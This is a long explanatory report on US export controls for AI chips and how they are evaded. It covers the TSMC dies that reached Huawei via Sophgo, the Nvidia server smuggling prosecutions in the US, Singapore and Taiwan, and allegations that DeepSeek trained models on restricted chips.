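# Evasion of US AI Chip Controls: Huawei and Sophgo, the Smuggling Prosecutions, DeepSeek and the 50% Affiliates Rule

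## What do US chip controls forbid, and how did TSMC dies reach Huawei?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before sending powerful processors, or servers containing them, to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and released the first of the current series on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) justifies the controls on the grounds that large AI models need the processing power of these chips and that China could use such models to improve its weapons and military planning.

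Restricted chips have reached Chinese companies despite the controls. US prosecutors have brought cases over smuggled Nvidia servers. Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend AI processors, obtained much of its silicon by a route that began with a manufacturing order at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is the world's largest foundry. Foundries make chips that other firms design. A foundry produces dies, which are single pieces of processed silicon. The foundry or another firm then packages one or more dies, often with memory, into a finished processor.

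### Controls on a country and controls on a company

Country-based controls depend on the product and its destination, so an exporter needs a license to ship a sufficiently powerful chip to China, whoever the buyer is. BIS measures power mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, one of the cut-offs in the regulations.

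BIS restricts specific buyers through its Entity List. Foreign organizations on the list may receive US-controlled goods only with a license, which BIS usually refuses.

A buyer can get around a country control by understating what a chip can do or by giving a false destination. To get around the Entity List, a listed company only needs an unlisted one to place the order. BIS has also tried to restrict sales based on who owns the buyer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the agency's headquarters rule covers advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS also has an affiliates rule for firms that listed companies own by 50% or more, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

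These controls bind a factory in Taiwan only because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Because TSMC's equipment includes US technology, US law bars it from making chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a license, according to an April 2025 Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. An AI chip that an unlisted Chinese firm orders on Huawei's behalf can therefore violate both restrictions, and the violation of the China restriction does not depend on Huawei's involvement.

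### Which Nvidia chips China could lawfully buy

The rules of 2022 and 2023 set performance limits, so the placing of the older Nvidia products below rests on their specifications.

- 2022: Nvidia loses the right to sell its leading AI processors, then the A100 and H100, to China without a license. Fortune (2025) dates the bar to that year. Nvidia offers China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips.
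- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), having learned that some chips still on sale were nearly as good for training AI models. The A800 and H800 now need a license too. Nvidia designs the weaker H20 to fit the new limits.
- April 2025: Nvidia discloses that the H20 also needs a license. In late July the Trump administration signals that it might allow sales, as Fortune reported. Licenses followed, but the H20 brought in only about $50 million in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, according to TrendForce.
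- January 15, 2026: BIS moves the more powerful H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- February 2026: Nvidia announces its first H200 license, for a small number of chips, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported. By late August it has shipped the first of them.

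Every chip on this list therefore needs a license today. The January 2026 policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. President Trump attached a 25% fee for the US government when he announced it, as Pillsbury notes. BIS (2026) also requires exporters to certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips.

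Permission to sell H200s to China has led to few sales so far. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter it covers. Nvidia's November outlook assumed no data-center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### The Sophgo orders

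The US put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In 2020 it extended its authority over foreign-made goods bound for Huawei, including TSMC's chips. TSMC had made chips for Huawei's Ascend series before then, and has repeatedly said it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020. Most of what the public knows about what happened next comes from a Reuters report that The Edge Malaysia published on October 27, 2024.

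Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List, ordered chips from TSMC. It was an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. In August 2024 a Taiwanese research institute described Bitmain as aiming to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips, so an order for AI chips from Sophgo would not have looked strange. But because Sophgo was Chinese, the order should still have raised the question of whether it needed a license.

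The Canadian research firm TechInsights then took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor released in 2022 that packages several chips together, and found a TSMC die inside. A source told Reuters about the finding on October 22, 2024, and said TSMC had notified Washington about two weeks earlier. A Taiwanese official said that around the same time TSMC stopped shipping to a client whose chip had turned up in a Huawei product, and two other people identified the client as Sophgo.

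Both Chinese companies denied wrongdoing. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. Sophgo said it had obeyed all laws, had never done business with Huawei, and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of seven nanometers or finer that could serve AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. (The nanometer figure names a generation of manufacturing process; smaller means more advanced.)

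The physical evidence covers only part of this chain, because a teardown can show that a Huawei processor contains a TSMC die but not how it got there. TechInsights (2025) confirmed on the record that it analyzed the 910B's package and die in 2024, but its statement does not mention TSMC. The finding that the die was TSMC's first became public through an unnamed source cited by Reuters. TSMC's acknowledgment that it had "proactively communicated" with the Commerce Department about the matter supports that finding.

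The evidence linking the die to Sophgo is weaker, since it rests on unnamed people who said that Sophgo's order matched the chip in the 910B. A close match would count against Sophgo, because a firm designing a chip for its own products would not normally produce the same die as the one in a competitor's processor. There is no public evidence of a handover from Sophgo to Huawei, and Reuters could not determine how the chip reached Huawei. Sophgo may have ordered for Huawei from the start, or sold the dies on through someone else. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" in an August 2026 letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. His claim is an allegation, and the Entity List decision did not require a trial.

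### How many dies

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the research institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, and inferred that they likely ended up with Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) state more definitely in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei received over 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Reuters did not report how Heim reached his estimate, and Patel and colleagues cite an earlier article for theirs. It is not clear that the two figures came from separate evidence, so their similarity may not confirm either one.

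How much computing that represents depends on what Huawei builds. The 910B uses one of these dies and the newer 910C uses two. If *B* and *C* are the numbers of each processor, then

*B* + 2*C* ≤ 2.9 million.

Huawei could make at most 2.9 million 910Bs, 1.45 million 910Cs, or some mixture of the two. Actual output would be lower because packaging ruins some dies. If 10% of the 910C packages failed, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 1.3 million 910Cs would be left.

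SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Assuming two dies for each 910C and one for each of the others, the 2025 shipments needed about 1.46 million dies. The 2024 shipments needed between 0.5 and 0.76 million, which brings the two-year total to roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million. The TSMC stock could have covered that total with 0.7 million or more dies left to allow for losses, and some of the dies Huawei used actually came from SMIC, China's leading foundry. This rough calculation makes it easier to believe SemiAnalysis's claim that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months of September 2025.

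The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die in an AI processor's package, also limited production. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had bought enough foreign HBM for 1.6 million 910Cs. On these figures, the memory would have run short at nearly the same point as the TSMC dies.

### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation of its work for Sophgo. They based that figure on the export regulations, which allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. A $1 billion fine would therefore require at least $500 million of sales, or about $170 for each of 2.9 million dies.

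Two other settlements over sales to Huawei, one before that report and one after it, were far below that ceiling. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of hard drives shipped to Huawei, about 27% of their value. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million on $72 million of sales, or half their value, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026). At Bosch's rate, a $1 billion penalty would imply $2 billion of TSMC sales. Either the Sophgo business was much larger than $500 million, or officials were considering an unusually severe penalty. The second is plausible, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement and fines the month before.

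Heim judged TSMC's conduct under the country control. The design was for AI, Heim said, so TSMC should not have made it for a company based in China, especially when the chips might go on to Huawei. By that reasoning, the government could make a case against TSMC without tracing how the chips reached Huawei. TSMC said it was cooperating and was committed to complying with the law.

The department normally opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond. It had taken no public action against TSMC when Reuters reported on the investigation, and no charge or settlement has become public since.

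### The foundry due diligence rule

Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on customers' descriptions of their chips, and some contracts barred foundries from examining the design files. In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. By January 2025, it had concluded that this test was too loose, because chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also have another company package an innocuous-looking die into a much more powerful product.

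The foundry due diligence rule of January 16, 2025 starts from facts that a foundry can check for itself. If it makes a logic chip on a 16/14-nanometer process or finer, or with a non-planar transistor structure, BIS presumes that the chip belongs to the strictest category of AI chip and is meant for data centers. The foundry must then treat it as restricted, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

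1. The designer has approved or authorized status. BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Authorized designers come from Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent in China, and let the foundry report on them to BIS. The designer must also attest that the chip's performance is below the limits, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS implements additional due diligence measures* notes.
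2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and Macau, and attests that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for packages without HBM.
3. An approved packaging company does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

The transistor count covers the whole package, and BIS estimates it by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. A 300-square-millimeter die on a process that fits 90 million per square millimeter holds 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. A package with two of these dies holds 54 billion and exceeds the limit, but a foundry that shipped the dies unpackaged would never find out. Sophgo, as a Chinese designer, could not have used the first route. The other two would have required TSMC or an approved packager to handle the finished product.

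In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. The foundry rule required foundries to presume that a chip was restricted, but it relied on the Diffusion Rule to require a license in every country. Without enforcement of the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether TSMC could skip the new checks when sending loose dies to an unapproved designer outside China, which might be a shell for a Chinese firm.

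In April 2026, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for designers seeking approval to December 31, 2026, which would have been pointless if the foundry rule were no longer in effect. According to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim urged BIS in June to stop foundries from making AI chips for Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. In August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS asking it to clarify that the foundry rule remained in effect. Some press coverage of that letter confused the foundry rule with the one BIS had dropped in May 2025.

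Huawei may have kept obtaining TSMC chips through other companies after the Sophgo case. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have networking chips made at TSMC, and that it had also had a data-center processor made there on a five-nanometer process. No official finding supports either claim.

### The November 2026 rule and TSMC's response

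BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Most of the new regulation concerns data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also gives designers fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption if they are in places where AI chips need a license, which now include Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as well as China.

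The change affects designers with neither approved nor authorized status, and its effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes a sharp cut to the approved-packager route, aimed at Chinese firms that order through shell companies in third countries. Chinese designers had the most to lose because they were never eligible for authorized status and had relied on attestations about the finished package.

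TSMC reacted to the new rules within days. It will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtain US licenses, according to unnamed Reuters sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes. TSMC has said publicly only that it knows of the rules and will comply where they apply.

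The 16-nanometer process is about a decade old, and foundries also use it to make many chips unrelated to AI. The reported pause threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). BIS is giving up precision for a test that does not depend on the customer's honesty, and much of the burden falls on makers of ordinary chips. They have until January 19, 2027 to submit comments to BIS.

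## What have the smuggling prosecutions shown?

The smuggling cases concern finished Nvidia products. Companies bought them through ordinary commercial channels and allegedly used a false buyer or destination to send them to China. The table lists the main US cases since August 2025. Everything in it is an allegation except the guilty pleas.

| Announced | Defendants | Goods | Alleged value | Alleged route | Latest reported status |
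|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions | Nvidia chips, including H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Charged; no plea at the first hearing |
| November 2025, Florida | Mathew Ho, Brian Raymond, Tony Li and Jing Chen | Nvidia chips, including 400 A100s | $3.9 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Charged with conspiracy |
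| December 2025, Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global; Benlin Yuan; Tom Gong | Nvidia H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | US warehouses, then Hong Kong and China, partly through Singapore | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged |
| March 2026, New York (Super Micro) | Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun | Servers with Nvidia chips | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted | Taiwan, then a company in Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
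| October 2026, California | Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer | Servers with Nvidia parts | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Indicted and arrested |

The values are not comparable because the Florida figure is money received, the Texas figure includes failed attempts to export, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is what an intermediary bought, whether or not it went to China. Some cases may have progressed further than the last column shows. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five federal cases and reported pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not link these outcomes to specific cases.

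### The Super Micro case, from order to inspection

Super Micro Computer is a US company that builds servers with Nvidia processors. Liaw co-founded it, sat on its board and was a senior vice president for business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme started with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang told executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. To get Super Micro's internal approval for the sales, the defendants and Company-1 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan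 and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted sales to Southeast Asia from May 15, so the conspirators may have been hurrying to ship the servers before then.

In August 2025 Super Micro audited Company-1's stock, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China and that the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place.

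The Commerce Department planned an inspection of its own that December. The day before, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at Company-1's law firm. Prosecutors filed a sealed indictment on March 17, 2026, and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They did not say in their announcement what first drew investigators to Company-1.

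If this account is right, the August audit failed because it established only that objects with the right labels were in the warehouse. Switching on a sample of the servers would have exposed the replicas. The audit also came too late to recover anything, a weakness of any end-use check done months after delivery.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. This is the only conviction in the case so far. Sun admitted four counts, one more than the March indictment contained. The counts include conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is set for September 2027.

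The plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and prosecutors say the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance staff. But a company's internal export checks are weak when the person trying to get around them is a founder and director.

### Relabeled chips and odd payments

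Hsu's case is better established than the others because Hsu and Hao Global admitted the crime. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

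Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, followed one consignment. Hsu flew from Houston to North Carolina on November 12, 2024, to inspect the chips, and sent paperwork describing them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong without a license. In February 2025, Commerce agents stopped a separate shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. CyberScoop reported from the plea agreement that Hao Global sold all $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's wording also covers attempts, so fewer may have arrived.

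The charges against Gong and Yuan concern activity inside the United States. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no license, and that workers in US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fictitious company, SANDKYAN. Yuan, who headed the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly told inspectors not to mention China and helped devise a story to persuade the authorities to release detained goods.

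Bank records supplied much of the evidence against ALX Solutions. The company sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of the supposed customers paid for them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to avoid US law. The chips included H100s, according to court papers described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

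The source of Lui's alleged payments is also odd. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving servers and have little reason to buy them. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an indictment charging Lui with three counts. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* identifies the restricted parts as Nvidia's.

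In the Florida case, the US Department of Justice charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a property firm that had never completed a property deal. A supplier could have discovered that with a short search.

Malaysia and Singapore recur in these cases because exports to them did not need a license at the time, so the paperwork could look valid when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the exporter knew the goods would be shipped on to another country.

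### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's police raided 22 locations on February 26, 2025, and arrested nine people. The next day, three men were charged with fraud by false representation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Customs officers were separately investigating possible import and export offenses.

Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, although US export controls are not part of its criminal law. Prosecutors say Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and later Jenny Lim, officers of the Aperia group of companies, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li Ming allegedly told Super Micro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. To win, prosecutors need to show that the statements were dishonest and false, but not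 that the servers contained restricted chips or ended up in China.

This also limits what a conviction would establish about smuggling. When the case began, officials would not say whether US controls covered the servers (techpartner.news, *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*). They later said the servers most likely contained controlled items and had gone on to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The final destination remains unknown.

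Police have since brought more charges. They charged Lim in April 2026, and in July they announced money-laundering charges against the Aperia officers and fraud charges against four companies. They also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). About S$38 million of the purchase money allegedly came from the fraud. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

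Singapore also charged a Chinese national, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers in November 2026. Shi was a director of one company, Superphi, and chief operating officer of another, NJ Global Financial. The companies acquired the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge for each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The purchases ran from May 2024 to February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

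Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. The charges against Shi therefore depend on the case against Aperia, which no court has yet decided. Five people and six companies now face charges.

AsiaOne reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which the home affairs minister said did not come from any country. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, instead links the investigation to US inquiries into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties. Tan also reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but a minister told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The 22% mostly reflects invoicing, so it cannot be used to measure smuggling through the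 city.

### Taiwan and Malaysia

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with B300 chips, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. They allege that 74 of the servers (57%) entered China, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutions that count the servers traced to China separately give a more useful number than those that report only what the suspects bought.

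Malaysian authorities are investigating whether a local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, imported AI hardware and then sent it to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. No charges have been reported in Malaysia.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was an Nvidia partner in the Asia-Pacific region. The US Commerce and Justice Departments rarely comment on open investigations, but they published a chronology of the Megaspeed investigation on November 16, 2026 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

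- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up signs of possible diversion.
- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
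- August 2025: Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, by the company's account.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They issued a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down Huang's role, and the government barred Huang from returning. Investigations of the company, Megaspeed, and six other people continue.

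BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, so the listing matters most for other suppliers, because a private "no sell" list does not bind them. No prosecutor has publicly charged Megaspeed, but BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

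Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has announced a count of all its restricted chips. An honest count could show that the chips are still where the company said they would be. After the Super Micro case, though, few people will trust a count unless outsiders choose which machines to test and confirm that they work.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 during the controversy. He had returned to the post by November 30, when the company said that a new compliance officer would report to the chief executive and the board.

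### How many chips reached China?

The US cases give a rough starting point for estimating how many processors were involved. The $510 million in the Super Micro case, Lui's $300 million and Hsu's $160 million come to about $970 million. Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers in one order, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, and with the usual eight processors per server, $970 million would buy about 28,000 processors. Counting everything that Company-1 bought raises the estimate to about 84,000. Newer servers cost more, so the money may have bought fewer processors than either estimate.

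The 917 servers in the Singapore case should not be added to this total, because Aperia also bought from Super Micro and the same machines could appear in more than one country's case.

Chinese purchase tenders that Reuters reviewed in 2024 point to a wider trade. In January, Reuters reported that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. In April, it found ten Chinese organizations that had obtained such chips inside servers from Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte after the US tightened its rules in late 2023. Some of these chips may have entered China lawfully before the restrictions, and public tenders leave out most private companies, which are the largest buyers of AI chips.

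Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made a broader estimate in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Drawing largely on press reports, they put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The median is better read as an informed guess than as a measurement, because the top of the range is tens of times the bottom and the reporters' sources may exaggerate the size of their deals.

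Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, the same month that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. The company later argued that building data centers from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, because it supports only authorized products. Smuggled servers probably are less useful without support, but the money in these cases, including the $50 million from China that Hsu admitted receiving, suggests that buyers were willing to accept the lack of support.

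If the allegations are true, the prosecuted shipments give a minimum size for the trade, since investigators will not have found every operation. Defendants have admitted to much less, including some shipments that agents stopped.

The prosecuted cases are a poor sample of smuggling as a whole. US prosecutors have the best chance when goods leave the United States, a suspect lives there or a payment passes through an American bank. A foreign company that buys and resells servers in Asia leaves less evidence that they can obtain. Large schemes also attract more attention than small ones, and careless smugglers are easier to convict. We therefore cannot infer the share of smuggled chips that pass through Malaysia or Singapore from the share of cases that do.

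The dates of the charges don't show whether smuggling is rising. Most of the conduct took place between 2023 and 2025, and the number of cases could have grown since then simply because more investigators are working on smuggling.

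## Did DeepSeek train its models on banned chips?

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, became famous in January 2025 for cheap models that rivaled some of the best American ones. US officials have since accused it of using Nvidia chips that the export rules bar from China. People arguing about this often confuse which chips DeepSeek owned or rented, which it used for a given model, and whether it got them lawfully at the time. A company could own smuggled chips but train a model on others, or train on a restricted chip it bought before the restriction.

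DeepSeek says it trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. It very probably trained V4, released in April 2026, on Blackwell chips, which can't be exported to China without a license, and nobody is known to have received one. There is no public proof of where those Blackwell chips were, so it is still unclear whether anyone broke US law.

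### The 2,048 chips behind V3

DeepSeek described V3's training in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used a cluster of 2,048 H800s and counted the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour):

- 2,664,000 for pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments
- 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts
- 5,000 for post-training, which makes a raw model more useful to people

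The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training would have taken about 54 days using all 2,048 chips.

The $5.576 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with designs and data, and it doesn't show how much the company spent on buying chips. Nor does it limit how many chips DeepSeek could have had. A company with 50,000 chips could use 2,048 to train V3 and the rest for experiments or serving customers, and its published figures would be the same.

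The disclosed hours are at least plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns.) V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so pre-training needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Over 2,664,000 GPU-hours, that comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, and a sixth of its rated speed with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for part of the work. A well-run cluster can reach that speed, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 without a hidden stock of chips.

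The same calculation would work for H100s, which compute as fast as H800s but exchange data faster. The main evidence that the chips were H800s is therefore DeepSeek's own statement. Its engineers worked hard to hide the delays caused by moving data around the cluster. A company with slow links would be expected to do this, but the same work would also benefit a company with H100s. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), called Chinese gains in efficiency "a direct response" to the export restrictions.

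If DeepSeek bought its H800s before October 2023, the purchase was lawful. The new license requirement applied to later shipments, not to machines already running in China. Dated invoices would show when DeepSeek bought the chips.

### Claims of a larger fleet and shell companies

After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in an interview that DeepSeek "has about fifty thousand H100s", according to Saleem in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. That would be about 24 times as many chips as in the V3 cluster. Wang's claim and DeepSeek's paper could both be true, since Wang was describing all of the company's chips and the paper covers a single training run. But no public inventory or sales record supports Wang's number.

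Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules. Nvidia can vouch for its own sales, but it knows much less about chips its customers resell. It also had a commercial reason to play down a claim that could lead to tighter controls.

Later in 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced US chips illegally. The official also accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Reuters repeated these claims in June 2026 in *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, and could not reach DeepSeek for comment.

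The alleged method is plausible, because defendants in the smuggling cases are accused of using similar intermediaries in the same region. But the official was unnamed and said only "tried", which does not establish that any chips arrived. The Singapore fraud case, which one press report linked to US inquiries about DeepSeek, has not established where the servers ended up.

### The Blackwell allegations

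In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said that buyers first installed the chips in data centers in countries that could lawfully receive them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). After the server suppliers had inspected the sites, the buyers reportedly took the equipment apart and shipped it to China.

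Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. It called the idea "far-fetched" but said it pursued any tip. Three months later, the Super Micro indictment alleged the use of replica servers, which made the idea more plausible.

A senior Trump administration official went further on February 23, 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

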